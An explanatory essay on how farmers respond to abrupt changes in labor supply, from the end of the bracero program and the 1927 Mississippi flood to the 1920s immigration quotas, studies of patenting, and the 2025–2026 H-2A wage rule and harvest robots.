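Unauthorized workers could explain the flat wages if they had taken the braceros' places, because growers would then have lost few workers. Most braceros went home when their contracts ended. Mexican records show that 189,528 left for the United States in 1963 and 188,512 came back, and that slightly more came back in 1964 than left. Unauthorized workers would therefore have had to arrive in a new wave in 1965. But US border agents caught hardly any more Mexicans in the next few years than before, even though the Border Patrol had slightly more staff.

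Arrests are an imperfect measure of how many people crossed the border, so Clemens and colleagues also used a count of all hired farm workers, including unauthorized ones. The results were consistent with growers replacing none of the braceros, but the count was missing for 11 of the 46 states. The sudden adoption of tomato harvesters is further evidence that growers were short of workers, at least in California. Growers would have had little reason to change the tomato plant, the machinery and the cannery's intake in two seasons if they could have hired as many pickers as before.

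In *Revisiting the Bracero Guest Worker Reforms* (2020), Robert Kaestner concluded that the data were too flawed to detect an effect on the labor market reliably, and that the finding of no effect was therefore "tentative at best". Clemens, Lewis and Postel replied in *Comment on Kaestner* (2020) that Kaestner had presented no evidence that wages or employment rose, had overlooked their robustness checks, and had not reanalyzed the data, which were public. They also rejected Kaestner's suggestion that a wave of illegal migration could explain the result, because they said no such wave had occurred.

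In *A Reproducibility Assessment*, an independent team (Collins, Dempsey and colleagues, 2026) later reproduced the main results from the original data and code. They then changed the year used to measure exposure, applied a newer statistical method, and handled missing employment figures differently. They found no strong reason to doubt the original findings, but cautioned that the margins of error were too wide to establish that the effect was exactly zero. This uncertainty matters more for jobs, where the range includes quite large changes, than for wages, where even the top of the range is small.

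These critics' objections concern the pay and employment of American workers, which the policy was supposed to improve. None of them dispute that tomato growers mechanized quickly.

### The forecast that followed

The rapid mechanization of the tomato harvest encouraged people to expect the same in other crops. The Department of Labor commissioned a three-volume study of fruit and vegetable mechanization, and its researchers concluded around 1970 that most efforts to build new harvesters would succeed. They expected farms to need no seasonal workers within a decade and urged the government to train workers for other jobs.

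Farms continued to rely on hand labor for some crops after the bracero program ended. More unauthorized workers came from Mexico in the 1970s, and the Center for Immigration Studies reports that growers responded by planting more of the crops that needed hand labor. According to the Wilson Center, many of these workers followed a path the program had opened, since braceros had become used to better-paid work in the United States. Research on labor-saving machines shrank as labor became plentiful again and critics sued over its public funding. In 2024, the United States had about 2.5 million hired farm workers, and people still picked most of its strawberries and head lettuce by hand.

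## Other abrupt changes in farm labor supply

California's tomato growers could replace the braceros quickly because a harvester was already on sale. This case may not be typical, since most employers who suddenly lose workers are less well prepared. Economists have studied several other labor supply shocks, or abrupt changes in the number of available workers that employers did not cause. In 1927, a flood led many Black workers to leave the lower Mississippi valley. In the 1920s, the United States also set quotas that sharply reduced immigration from southern and eastern Europe. Between 1910 and 1940, some farm counties received far more immigrants than others, so economists can check whether gaining workers had the opposite effect from losing them.

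### Why planters tried to keep their workers

Cotton planters in the lower Mississippi valley depended on Black sharecroppers and laborers and worked hard to keep them from leaving. Southern laws made it a crime to hire another planter's workers, or to be both unemployed and homeless. Planters also offered their workers some protection from white violence, which mattered a great deal to people with few civil rights. Some planters threatened workers with violence to control them.

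Hornbeck and Naidu (2013), in *When the Levee Breaks*, use a simple model to show how this kept labor cheap. A Black worker could earn a wage of n in the North. Leaving meant giving up the planter's protection, worth a dollars a year, and paying the cost of moving, which was equivalent to m dollars a year. The planter could therefore keep the worker for a wage of

w = n − a − m

Suppose a northern job pays $600 a year, a planter's protection is worth $100 a year to a worker, and moving north would cost the worker the equivalent of $100 a year. The planter then has to pay only $400 to keep the worker. If the value of protection and the cost of moving both fall by half, the planter has to pay $500, or 25 percent more, and some machines that used to lose money will become profitable.

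### After the flood of 1927

In 1927 the Mississippi broke its levees in 145 places and flooded 26,000 square miles. Red Cross camps took in 45 percent of the Black population of the flooded areas in Mississippi, Louisiana and Arkansas. Local planters controlled the camps in practice and could apply to have their workers sent back to them. In one case, the National Guard whipped 21 Black workers for trying to escape.

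This treatment destroyed much of the workers' trust in planters' protection. Families who had lost their homes also had less to lose by leaving. In the model, both a and m fell. In November 1927, an engineering magazine reported that between two-thirds and four-fifths of families had left some parts of the Delta, and that farm-machinery salesmen were busy there.

Hornbeck and Naidu measured the flood's effects in 163 cotton-growing counties in Arkansas, Louisiana, Mississippi and Tennessee. They compared counties in the same state that had been similar before the flood but had flooded to different extents. By 1930, the Black share of the population had fallen by 14 percent in fully flooded counties relative to dry ones, and it stayed lower for decades. White people moved in, so the total population hardly changed, but planters had lost their cheapest workers.

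The table shows how farming changed in fully flooded counties relative to counties that did not flood. The ranges come from two versions of the analysis, one of which also accounts for geography, such as distance from the river and suitability for cotton.

| | 1930 | 1940 |
|---|---|---|
| Value of farm equipment | No clear difference | 46 to 81% higher |
| Tractors per 100 farms | About 1 more | About 4 more |
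| Horses and mules | 5 to 14% more | 17 to 20% more |
| Average farm size | No clear difference | 3 to 20% larger |

The large increase in equipment overstates how far planters had mechanized. The census figure for equipment included wagons, cotton gins, cars and trucks as well as tractors, which were still rare. Farmers in flooded counties were also working 23 to 32 percent more land by 1940, relative to dry counties, so the value of equipment per acre of farmland rose by only about 19 to 37 percent.

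Planters still needed many workers for the fall picking, which probably slowed their response. Farms in flooded counties grew much faster in the 1950s and 1960s, when mechanical pickers became widely available. At least one large plantation, the Delta and Pine Land Company, did not adopt tractors until the Second World War because people disapproved of the unemployment tractors would cause, even though the flood had left the company with almost no workers.

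The gap between flooded and dry counties opened after 1930 and kept growing, which is hard to explain by planters replacing lost equipment with newer models. In that case, spending should have jumped at once, and the dry counties should have caught up as their own equipment wore out. Hornbeck and Naidu also checked counties near other large Southern rivers, which had similar farms but no flood in 1927, and found no comparable change.

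The main weakness is that most of the increase came during the Depression and the New Deal, which also changed Southern farming. The results hold when the analysis accounts for several kinds of New Deal spending. But politicians who had made contacts while seeking flood relief may have used them to get New Deal money too, so the effects of the flood and the New Deal are hard to separate completely.

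Land prices help explain why planters had fought to keep their workers. In the years after the flood, the value of an acre of farmland in flooded counties barely changed or fell slightly. If planters had been overlooking a profitable opportunity to mechanize, losing workers would have pushed them to take it, and land values should have risen. Planters bought more equipment because they had lost cheap labor, and they would probably have preferred to keep the labor.

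### The immigration quotas of the 1920s

Close to a million immigrants a year came to the United States in the early twentieth century. In 1921 Congress limited arrivals from Europe to 360,000 a year, and in 1924 it passed a stricter law that eventually reduced the limit to 150,000. The 1924 law based each country's quota on how many of its people lived in the United States in 1890, when few had come from southern or eastern Europe. Those regions' share of immigrants fell from 70 percent in the 1910s to 15 percent after 1924. The quotas did not apply to Canadians or Mexicans.

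Immigrants often settle near people from their own country, so the quotas affected some places much more than others. Abramitzky, Ager and colleagues (2021), in *The Effect of Immigration Restrictions on Local Labor Markets*, calculated the exposure of 460 local areas as

exposure = Σ (share of the 1900 population born in country c) × (share of expected immigration from c that the quotas blocked)

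where the sum runs over all countries. The quotas blocked an estimated 96 percent of expected immigration from Italy but none from Germany. If 5 percent of an area's people were born in Italy, its exposure was 4.8 percentage points. If they were born in Germany instead, it was zero. Abramitzky and colleagues then compared areas that had similar shares of immigrants but different exposure.

For each point of exposure, rural areas received about 0.7 fewer new immigrants per 100 working-age men over the decade. Other workers do not seem to have replaced them, although the margin of error is wide enough to include full replacement. In the sugar beet fields, however, Mexican workers gradually replaced Russian Germans.

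Farmers in more exposed areas planted more wheat. Each point of exposure raised wheat's share of cultivated land by 0.82 percentage points, with an uncertainty range from almost zero to 1.6 points. *More Hands, More Power?* (Lafortune, Tessada and González-Velosa, 2013) compares the labor that crops needed, using studies from the 1930s. Around 1910, an acre of corn took 28.7 hours of work a year and an acre of wheat took 12.7, so switching an acre from corn to wheat saved 16 hours even without new machinery.

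Abramitzky and colleagues describe this as a shift to capital-intensive farming, because wheat growers used more machinery. But they could not measure farm machinery directly. The census did not count tractors in each county until 1925, after the quotas had begun, and the number of horses and mules per worker showed no clear change. Tractors were also spreading quickly in wheat country during the 1920s, so some farmers may have switched to wheat because tractors had made it cheaper to grow rather than because they were short of workers.

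The timing is also imprecise. The farm comparison uses censuses from 1900 and 1910 and from 1925 and 1930. Between those two periods, and before the quotas, the First World War stopped most European immigration, largely in the same places that the quotas later affected. To check for earlier trends, Abramitzky and colleagues repeated their population analysis as if the quotas had begun around 1900. Cities and mining areas passed this test, since immigrants had still been arriving there. In rural areas, the imaginary quotas appeared to reduce immigration slightly more than the real ones did, although both estimates are rough. The rural results are therefore weaker evidence than the urban ones.

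Other workers moved into cities after the quotas reduced European immigration. For each point of exposure to the quotas, urban areas received about 1.5 fewer new European immigrants per 100 working-age men but gained 2.6 other workers, about a quarter of them from Canada, Mexico and the Caribbean. Factories in exposed cities did not add more machine power per worker than factories elsewhere.

Mining areas lost immigrant miners and could not replace them. Mines could not easily mechanize either, because miners still did much of the drilling, blasting and loading by hand, and machines for this work spread mainly in the 1940s. Output and investment per worker also seem to have fallen, though the estimates are imprecise. Something similar happened to lettuce and strawberry growers after the bracero program ended.

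### Tractors along the Canadian border

In *Farm Mechanization on an Otherwise "Featureless" Plain* (2018), Byron Lew and Bruce Cater studied tractors by comparing farms on either side of the US-Canada border in the northern Great Plains. The land and the main crop, wheat, were much the same on both sides, but immigration policy differed. The Canadian government had long recruited settlers and farm workers from Europe and North America, according to the Encyclopedia of Saskatchewan's *Farm Labourers*.

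The plains are a good place for such a test because tractors already suited the work there. *What the Birdman Saw* (Butcher 2022) retells a 1922 North Dakota newspaper story about an airplane passenger who watched tractors prepare 360 acres for planting and saw horse teams still working long after the tractors had finished. Farmers on both sides of the border could buy the same kind of tractor, so a difference in adoption is more likely to reflect labor costs than tractor quality.

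According to Abramitzky and colleagues, Lew and Cater concluded that the slowdown in immigration sped up mechanization on American farms. This supports the labor-cost explanation more directly than a shift to wheat does, because a farmer can plant more wheat without buying a tractor.

However, besides different immigration policies, farmers on the two sides of the border had different banks, taxes and tariffs, any of which could have affected tractor sales. The difference in immigration policy was also smaller than it looks, because Canada restricted immigration in this period too, and Canadians could still move to the United States outside the quotas. If farm workers crossed the border to earn more, they would have narrowed the gap in labor costs that the comparison relies on.

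### When more workers arrived

If losing workers encourages farmers to save labor, gaining workers should have the opposite effect. Lafortune and colleagues tested this with data on about 2,700 counties from 1910 to 1940. They could not simply compare counties with more and fewer farm workers, because workers tend to move where farming is doing well.

Instead, they used where earlier immigrants had settled to predict where later ones would go. For example, if a county had 1 percent of the country's Norwegians in 1900, they assigned it 1 percent of the country's Norwegian farmers and farm laborers in each later census. They then used these predictions to estimate the effect of extra workers, comparing counties within the same state. When the predicted number rose by 1 percent, the actual number of farmers and farm laborers per acre, including those born in the United States, rose by about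 0.2 percent.

Farmers responded to extra workers by growing less wheat. A 10 percent increase in workers per acre reduced wheat's share of farmland by 0.5 to 0.7 percentage points, from an average of 6 percent. The shares of corn and hay rose, and farms became smaller. Cotton's share did not increase, even though cotton needed far more labor than any of these crops.

The effect depended on whether farmers had a choice of crops. In counties that had grown several crops in 1900, farmers mostly changed what they planted. In counties where one crop covered more than a quarter of the farmland, farmers changed their crops less, probably because the soil and climate suited little else. They changed their methods more, and the value of machinery per worker fell further.

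Across all counties, machinery per worker fell by about 1 percent for each 1 percent increase in workers per acre. This would happen if farmers kept the machinery they had and more people shared it, so it does not by itself show a move away from machines. The value of machinery per acre showed no clear change. The estimated effect on the number of tractors was negative but too imprecise to be informative, partly because the early tractor figures are poor. The analysis assumes that no county had tractors in 1910 and estimates the 1920 county figures from state totals.

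Through the change in crops alone, a 10 percent increase in workers should have reduced machinery per acre by 3 to 4 percent. The actual fall was between 0.4 and 1.5 percent, and may have been zero. For a given crop, then, farmers with more workers seem to have used slightly more machinery on each acre, rather than replacing machines with workers. This would make sense if much of their equipment, such as horse-drawn plows, needed more workers to operate it. An earlier draft, Lafortune, Tessada and González-Velosa (2012), reported that extra workers made the overall mix of inputs more capital-intensive. The finding on crops appears in both versions and is more reliable than the findings on machinery.

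### How the responses compare

The table sets these studies beside the bracero evidence.

| Shock and study | Comparison | Effect on machinery | Other responses | When it appeared | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of the bracero program, 1964 (Clemens and colleagues) | States with more and fewer braceros | Machine share of California's processing tomatoes rose from 1% to 95% | Lower output of crops without machines | 1 to 4 years | Tomato comparison covers only two states |
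| Mississippi flood, 1927 (Hornbeck and Naidu) | Flooded and dry counties | Equipment worth 46 to 81% more | White people moved in; more land farmed | Not visible after 3 years, large after 13 | Depression and New Deal came at the same time |
| US quotas, 1921 and 1924 (Abramitzky and colleagues) | Areas with immigrants from different countries | Not measured directly on farms | More wheat; new workers in cities | Within 9 years | No county tractor counts before 1925 |
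| US quotas, 1921 and 1924 (Lew and Cater) | US and Canadian plains | Faster mechanization on the US side | Not the focus of the study | During the 1920s | Other policies also differed at the border |
| Immigrant arrivals, 1910 to 1940 (Lafortune and colleagues) | Counties in the same state | Less per worker, no clear change per acre | Less wheat, more corn and hay, smaller farms | Between censuses ten years apart | Early tractor counts are estimates |

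All five studies suggest that farmers adjust to the supply of labor, usually in the direction the labor-cost explanation predicts, but the findings on machines are less consistent. The clearest increases in machinery came after the bracero program ended and on the American plains, where farmers could buy a machine to do the job they were short of workers for. In the Delta, planters bought more equipment but few tractors.

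In the two studies that found changes in crops, farmers grew more wheat when they lost immigrants and less when they gained them. These results support each other less than they seem to, because both studies use where immigrants lived in 1900 to predict the supply of workers, and the years they cover overlap. If places with many Italians or Russians differed from their neighbors in some other way that affected wheat growing, both results could be wrong for the same reason.

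Switching crops can save as much labor as buying a machine, but it is easy to miss in statistics on machinery. It also makes mechanization hard to forecast from labor costs alone, because a farmer in a county with several suitable crops may respond to higher wages by planting wheat instead of buying a machine to harvest corn. Employers who can find other workers, as the urban factories did after 1924, may change even less.

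The response times are hard to compare because researchers have yearly figures for tomatoes but only have censuses five or ten years apart for the earlier shocks. Farmers may have switched to wheat within two or three years of the quotas, but no census would have recorded it before 1925. The delay in the Delta is more certain, since the 1930 census came three years after the flood and showed no clear increase in the value of equipment. Tomato growers most likely mechanized faster because they could buy a harvesting machine, which cotton planters could not yet do.

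None of these shocks shows whether scarce labor leads people to invent machines. In each case, farmers chose among crops and equipment that already existed or that others were already developing. Hornbeck and Naidu think the flood affected too small an area to have encouraged new inventions, because a manufacturer needs a much larger market than a few dozen counties.

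## Whether scarce labor also produces new machines

Scarce labor could speed up the purchase of existing machines without producing many new ones. A farmer will buy a harvester if it pays for itself on one farm, but an inventor has to sell enough of them to recover the cost of development. Higher wages raise the price farmers will pay for a machine that replaces workers, but they don't make the machine easier to build. For some kinds of technology, economists expect scarce labor to reduce invention.

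### Why fewer workers can mean fewer inventions

Suppose an inventor spends R dollars on development, supplies each machine at a cost of c dollars a year, and rents out N of them at p dollars a year. Over one year, the invention pays if

N × (p − c) > R

The price of a machine that replaces workers can't be higher than the wages it saves. In a hypothetical example, a machine costs $2,000 a year to supply and replaces one worker who earns $2,500. The inventor can earn at most $500 on each machine, or $500,000 on 1,000 machines. If the wage rises by 20 percent, to $3,000, the most the inventor can earn doubles to $1 million, so a machine that costs $800,000 to develop becomes worth inventing.

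Scarce labor can make it less profitable to invent a better picking tool, which helps each worker pick more but doesn't replace anyone. Suppose the inventor earns $100 on each tool and can sell one to each of 10,000 workers, or $1 million in all. If 3,000 of the workers leave, the total falls to $700,000, and a tool that costs $800,000 to develop is no longer worth inventing.

San (2021), in *Labor Supply and Directed Technical Change*, formally models both cases. A larger workforce leads to more inventions when technology raises each worker's output, but it lowers wages and leads to fewer inventions when technology replaces workers. San's example of the first kind of technology is fertilizer, and the example of the second is the tomato harvester.

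In San's model, labor scarcity encourages the invention of labor-replacing machines only within a certain range of wages. If wages are below the cost of supplying a machine, nobody invents one. If wages are already above the inventor's most profitable price for the machine, a further rise does not increase the incentive to invent it.

In *When Does Labor Scarcity Encourage Innovation?* (2010), the economist Daron Acemoglu derived a more general rule that scarce labor encourages advances in strongly labor-saving technology and discourages advances in strongly labor-complementary technology. A technology is strongly labor saving if improving it reduces the amount that one extra worker adds to output, and strongly labor complementary if improving it increases that amount.

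In one of Acemoglu's examples, machines and workers share the tasks, and the company that supplies the technology chooses how much weight, θ, to give to machines. With the other inputs fixed, its best choice is

θ = 1 − L^(1/3)

where L is the amount of labor employed. If L is 1/64, θ is 0.75 and the wage is 4. A minimum wage of 5 cuts employment by nearly half, to 1/125, and raises θ to 0.80. Total output can rise or fall, depending on the model's other values.

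Many standard models of economic growth predict the opposite, that scarce labor discourages invention, because they assume that better technology always makes an extra worker more valuable. Wages have risen over the long run as technology has improved, but this doesn't prove the assumption, because Acemoglu shows that wages can also rise over time in an economy where each new machine replaces workers. He suggests that scarce labor may have encouraged invention in the nineteenth century but may not do so today.

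Acemoglu also explains why buying a machine because labor is expensive isn't necessarily progress. If American manufacturers used more machinery than British ones only because American workers cost more, the same machinery would have reduced British output, net of the machinery's cost, since British manufacturers would otherwise have bought it too. An invention can benefit the economy more broadly because its inventor usually captures only part of the gain.

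### Harvesting patents after 1964

San tested these ideas using the end of the bracero program, which took far more workers from some crops than from others. The study covers the 16 crops that used the most foreign labor in 1964. The foreign share of seasonal labor ranged from 55 percent for lettuce to 2 percent for tobacco.

San searched the full text of US harvesting and mowing patents for the names of these crops and assigned each patent to the first crop it mentioned. The paper's text gives 2,563 patents from 1948 to 1985, which matches the table in San's 2020 draft. But the crop counts in the 2021 version add up to 2,463, and that version's average of 4.06 patents per crop per year before 1965 fits the lower total.

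San compared crops the way Clemens and colleagues compared states, but measured patents instead of wages. Each extra percentage point in a crop's share of foreign labor was associated with about 3.3 percent more patents after the program ended, and these increases compound. Weighting patents by how often later patents cited them lowers the figure to 2.3 percent. Tomato patents roughly doubled relative to apple patents, as the 3.3 percent estimate implies for a crop whose foreign share was 22 points higher.

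The estimate implies that lettuce patents should have risen about fivefold relative to apple patents, but the two rose by nearly the same proportion. There were only 25 lettuce patents in the period, so chance could explain some of the gap. Lettuce may also have been too hard to harvest by machine for the loss of workers to make much difference.

The average effect is also uncertain, because there are only 16 crops. The 2020 draft, which allowed for the relation between a crop's patent counts in different years, has a margin of error that runs from under 1 percent to nearly 6 percent for each point of foreign labor.

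Crops that relied on braceros might have attracted more inventors after 1964 for some other reason. To address this, San used two outside factors to predict how many braceros a crop used: the average distance from Mexico of the land where farmers grew it, and the Mexican share of the population there in 1940. The estimated increase in patents per percentage point of foreign labor was 4.9 percent using distance, 3.0 percent using population, and 4.5 percent using both. The population estimate was only marginally significant.

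These estimates are reliable only if being close to Mexico affected changes in patenting after 1964 solely through the loss of braceros. That may not be exactly true, because many of the crops grown near Mexico were grown in California, where a large public university was developing harvesters.

The effect was also stronger for tasks that needed more labor. San compared three classes of patents using California records of the hours each task needed.

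| Patent class | Average share of a crop's labor | Change in patents per point of foreign labor |
|---|---|---|
| Working the soil, including thinning and weeding | 15% | 0.5% fall, not clearly different from zero |
| Cultivation, including pruning and irrigation | 26% | 0.9% rise, not clearly different from zero |
| Harvesting | 50% | 3.1% rise |

The theory predicts this if inventors are trying to replace expensive workers. But most braceros worked in the harvest, so growers also lost the most workers there. The comparison can't separate the effect of a task needing a lot of labor from the effect of losing more of the people who did it.

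### More inventions or different ones

By San's counts, inventors filed a total of about 65 harvesting patents a year for the 16 crops both before and after the program ended.

| Crops | Patents a year, 1948–1964 | Patents a year, 1965–1985 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten crops with at least 13% foreign labor | 13.4 | 26.5 | 99% rise |
| Cotton | 29.1 | 13.2 | 54% fall |
| Five other crops with less than 4% foreign labor | 22.5 | 25.0 | 11% rise |
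| All 16 crops | 64.9 | 64.8 | No change |

The total might have fallen if the program had continued, so the table doesn't rule out that scarce labor increased invention overall. San's method can't show whether it did, because it compares crops with one another. The results are better evidence that inventors turned to the crops that had lost workers.

Cotton may make the shift look larger than it was. Machines already picked most American cotton by 1964, so inventors may have been losing interest in cotton harvesting anyway. San's main method also gives more weight to crops with many patents, and cotton accounted for 45 percent of them before 1965. Using the logarithm of the patent count and leaving out years without patents lowers the estimated effect from 3.3 percent to 1.5 percent. But even without cotton, patents grew much faster for the ten exposed crops than for the other five.

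Patents for grapes increased more than for any other crop, from 13 in the 17 years before the program ended to 124 in the next 21. Foreign workers had supplied only 3 percent of the labor for grapes, so their departure can't explain much of the increase. The union raise for table grape harvesters in 1966 may have contributed.

### What patent counts miss

A patent records an idea that its owner thought worth protecting, but many patented machines, like most early cotton pickers, never come into wide use. Weighting patents by citations favors ideas that influenced later inventors, but it doesn't show whether farmers bought the machines.

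Harvesting patents also leave out much of the work that made machines usable. They would not include the tougher tomato or the single-germ beet seed, for example. If labor shortages led breeders to redesign crops, San's figures would not count that work.

Timing is another difficulty, because the increase in patents for exposed crops peaked only three to four years after the program ended, while the tomato harvester took about 15 years to develop. San thinks some of the inventions were ready or nearly ready in 1964, and that the expected shortage may have given their inventors a "nudge" to finish or patent them. Growers had been paying more for braceros since 1962, so some inventors may have started work then.

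San found no sign that patents for exposed crops were already growing faster before 1965, and the increase lasted at least 15 years. San therefore concludes that most of the response was new invention. That seems right for the later patents, but some of them may have been improvements to machines that growers bought because of the shortage. One example in the study is a 1973 patent for improving a mechanical grape harvester. Such improvements could also explain why patenting stayed high in the 1970s, when farm labor was becoming easier to find again.

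The new machines don't seem to have made up for the lost workers. San compared farmland values from 1950 to 1982 in counties that grew more and less of the exposed crops. After 1964, land in the more exposed counties lost value relative to land in the less exposed ones, and it did not recover. This happened only in states that had used braceros. As in the Mississippi Delta after the flood, land values provide no evidence that losing workers made growers better off. Consumers or growers elsewhere may still have gained from cheaper food or better machines, but local land prices would not reflect those gains.

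### Emigration from Sweden and immigration to Germany

About a quarter of Sweden's population emigrated in the late nineteenth and early twentieth centuries, mostly to the United States. *Mass Migration and Technological Change* (Andersson, Karadja and Prawitz, 2022) studies how this emigration affected invention in about 2,400 Swedish municipalities between 1867 and 1914.

A weak local economy could have both driven people to emigrate and affected invention, so Andersson and colleagues used the frosts that ruined harvests in the 1860s to isolate the effect of emigration. A bad frost increased emigration more in places near one of the two main ports, because the journey from there was cheaper. Early emigrants then sent home letters and prepaid tickets, so the same places kept losing people for decades. The researchers separately controlled for any direct effect of frost or of living near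 a port.

A 10 percent increase in emigrants raised the number of patents by about 6 percent. Most of the increase came from municipalities with many inventions, not from places that had produced none. Patents rose most in machinery and in the labor-intensive farming and food industries. Farms also had fewer unskilled workers per draft animal and used more horses, which pulled the mowing machines and binders of the time.

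Andersson and colleagues attribute this mainly to higher labor costs. Emigrants who returned from America could also have brought back ideas. The study found no link between return migration and patents after accounting for emigration, but could not rule out some influence. San points out that permanent migrants are also customers and possible inventors, so their movement changes more than the supply of labor. Braceros usually stayed for only a few months, so the end of their program is a cleaner test of how labor supply affects invention.

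In *Labor supply and automation innovation*, Danzer, Gaessler and Feuerbaum (2024) used a German policy that assigned immigrants to regions in the 1990s and 2000s to study the effect of gaining workers. Regions that gained more low-skilled workers produced fewer automation patents. A 2020 working paper of the same title, from the same project, found that one extra worker per 1,000 manual and unskilled workers reduced automation innovation by 0.05 patents. The effect was strongest two years after the immigrants arrived, and it appeared only in industries with many low-skilled workers.

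The fall was largest among big manufacturing companies. These companies can develop machines for their own factories, so a change in their labor costs may affect their research directly. Most growers could not, and had to wait for a university or an equipment manufacturer to develop a machine for their crop.

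## Guest workers, deportations and harvest robots in the 2020s

The labor supply for fruit, vegetable and dairy farmers in the United States is changing again, and this time federal policy both reduces and adds to it. Immigration enforcement removes workers who are in the country illegally and discourages others from coming. The H-2A visa lets farmers hire foreigners for seasonal jobs, and in October 2025 the government cut the minimum pay for most of those jobs. Robots can already milk cows and kill weeds, and prototypes have picked apples and strawberries. The next few years will therefore test how much labor costs affect farmers' decisions to buy robots.

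### The workers at risk

About 42 percent of crop workers in a 2021–2022 government survey had no permission to work in the country. The figure appears in the U.S. Department of Labor's *Adverse Effect Wage Rate Methodology for the Temporary Employment of H-2A Nonimmigrants* (2025), the rule that cut guest workers' pay. By September 2025, illegal border crossings were 93 percent below their peak of the previous four years. Confirmed voluntary departures rose from 592 in February 2025 to 4,241 in July. The crossing and departure figures cover all immigrants, so they don't show how many people left farm work.

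The department cited an estimate that mass deportations would remove 225,000 workers from agriculture. It also cited Zachariah Rutledge and Pierre Mérel's finding that a 10 percent fall in the farm workforce can reduce fruit and vegetable production by as much as 4.2 percent. The department expected much larger losses, because 42 percent of crop workers lacked authorization. But losses that large would follow only if most of those workers stopped working, and the department had no count of how many had.

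A halt in new arrivals also affects farms more slowly than the end of the bracero program did. In the same survey, 84 percent of crop workers were settled in one place, and they had been with their employer for eight years on average. But the workforce is aging. About 36 percent were at least 44, up from less than 15 percent in 2000, so growers will lose many of them to retirement even without deportations.

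### More guest workers

To hire through H-2A, a farmer must first show that not enough American workers are available. The law sets no annual limit on visas. Guest workers now make up roughly a sixth of the agricultural workforce (Wallace 2026, *Trump’s farmworker pay cut moved $2.5 billion a year from workers*).

The Department of Labor certified a record 398,258 H-2A jobs in fiscal 2025. In the first half of fiscal 2026, from October to March, it certified 254,688 jobs, up 17 percent from a year earlier, according to Castillo's *H-2A Program Usage Continues to Accelerate*, written for the American Farm Bureau Federation, a farmers' lobby. Certifications in Washington, the largest apple-growing state, rose 67 percent.

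This growth did not continue into the spring. The U.S. Department of Labor's *H-2A Temporary Agricultural Program* (2026) gives a total of 349,867 jobs by the end of June, against 317,459 a year earlier. The total was up 10 percent, but the department certified about 4 percent fewer jobs from April to June than in the same months of 2025. Some employers may simply have applied earlier. More than a tenth of the jobs were for farm machinery operators, so farms also use the visa to hire people to run machines.

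Lower pay probably explains some of the increase. In The Packer's *New Interim Wage Rule Drives a Massive Wave of H-2A Visa Adoptions*, the head of a farm employers' council says growers who had avoided the program as a financial burden now see benefits in it. Castillo also points to an August 2025 court decision striking down an earlier rule that had raised pay for jobs with mixed duties. Certifications had risen every year since 2012, so some growth was likely anyway.

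### The wage rule and the court case

The government sets a minimum wage for H-2A jobs so that guest workers don't undercut American workers. This minimum used to be the average farmworker wage in each state or region, which the Department of Agriculture measured in its Farm Labor Survey. The department ended the survey in August 2025.

The October rule replaced it with a survey that mostly covers employers other than farms, such as labor contractors. The rule also divided jobs into two levels. The minimum for entry-level jobs is the average pay of the lowest-paid third of workers, and according to the Wallace article, the department expected 92 percent of jobs to be entry-level. Because employers provide guest workers with free housing, they can pay them a further $3.00 an hour less in California and $1.20 less in Alabama.

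The U.S. Department of Labor argued that enforcement would leave farms short of workers, that Americans would not take the jobs, and that growers of many crops could not mechanize immediately. It also argued that high minimum pay had encouraged growers to hire people illegally. It estimated that the rule would move $2.46 billion a year from workers to employers, or about $6,200 for each job certified in fiscal 2025, and lead farmers to hire about 119,000 more guest workers.

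The table shows how the rates published with the rule changed the minimum for entry-level jobs. California's own minimum wage limited the cut there.

| State | 2025 minimum | New entry-level rate | After housing adjustment | Minimum a guest worker must get | Cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California | $19.97 | $16.45 | $13.45 | $16.90 (state minimum wage) | 15% |
| Arkansas | $14.83 | $13.40 | $12.27 | $12.27 | 17% |
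| Mississippi | $14.83 | $9.74 | $8.59 | $8.59 | 42% |
| Louisiana | $14.83 | $9.59 | $8.24 | $8.24 | 44% |

The United Farm Workers union sued in November 2025. On August 26, 2026, Kirk Sherriff, a federal judge in California, ruled the method unlawful. According to Wallace, Sherriff found that the department had set most guest workers' pay "well below the relevant market wages" without properly considering its duty to protect American workers. Sherriff also found that the department had wrongly skipped public comment.

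Sherriff left the lower rates in force until the Department of Labor replaces them. If the department misses its December 30, 2026 deadline, the rates return to those set under the Biden administration. The department's *OFLC Announces Updates to Implementation of the H-2A Adverse Effect Wage Rate* (2026) warns employers that they might later owe back pay for work done from September 2. It adds that they owe none yet and that the department may still challenge the order.

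### What an hour of labor costs

Guest workers cost growers much more than their wages. The U.S. Department of Labor cites research estimating the other costs at at least about $10,000 per worker. Most of this is housing, which costs $9,000 to $13,000. Travel from the worker's home country costs $400 to $650.

If a guest worker works 1,000 hours in a season, those costs add $10 an hour, bringing a California grower's total to $29.97 an hour at the 2025 rate and $26.90 under the new rule. Local workers cost less because most already have housing. Their average wage was about $19.97, because the government based the 2025 minimum on that average.

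A hypothetical harvest robot costs $60,000 a year, saves 100 hours of picking per acre, and adds $2,000 per acre in running costs and lost fruit. The acreage at which it breaks even depends on whose labor it replaces.

| Labor the robot would replace in California | Cost per hour | Break-even size |
|---|---|---|
| Local workers | $19.97 | None, at any size |
| Guest workers, October 2025 rule | $26.90 | 87 acres |
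| Guest workers, earlier 2025 rate | $29.97 | 60 acres |

Enforcement can therefore encourage some growers to buy a robot, while the wage rule discourages others. A grower who loses local workers and hires guest workers instead pays 35 percent more per hour, even after the rule's wage cut, and may find the robot worth buying. A grower who already used guest workers pays 10 percent less and needs about 44 percent more land to justify the same robot. In Louisiana, the total cost of guest labor falls from $24.83 an hour to $18.24, which makes hand picking cheaper than the robot on a farm of any size.

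Guest workers also limit how far enforcement can raise farm pay. The average farm worker in Mexico earned the equivalent of $1.59 an hour in 2022, so plenty of people would come for the American minimum. Growers who can hire as many guest workers as they need at $26.90 an hour have little reason to pay much more, no matter how many local workers leave. California's tomato growers lost this option when the bracero program ended. In practice the limit is less strict, because some growers can't find or build enough housing.

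These wages are hard to plan around. Western Grower & Shipper (2026), a trade magazine, told growers that H-2A might now be the best way to find steady staff, but warned that the lawsuit could cause "mid-season whiplash". A robot might have to run for eight years to pay for itself, but the October rule lasted less than 11 months before a judge found it unlawful. Some growers will probably wait to see what happens to wages, even if a robot would save them money today.

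### Dairies without guest workers

Cows need milking all year, so dairies generally can't replace lost workers with people on seasonal visas. But dairies can buy milking robots, which Dutch farmers began using in 1992. Dairy farming is therefore a better test than fruit growing of how farmers respond to immigration enforcement when a machine is available.

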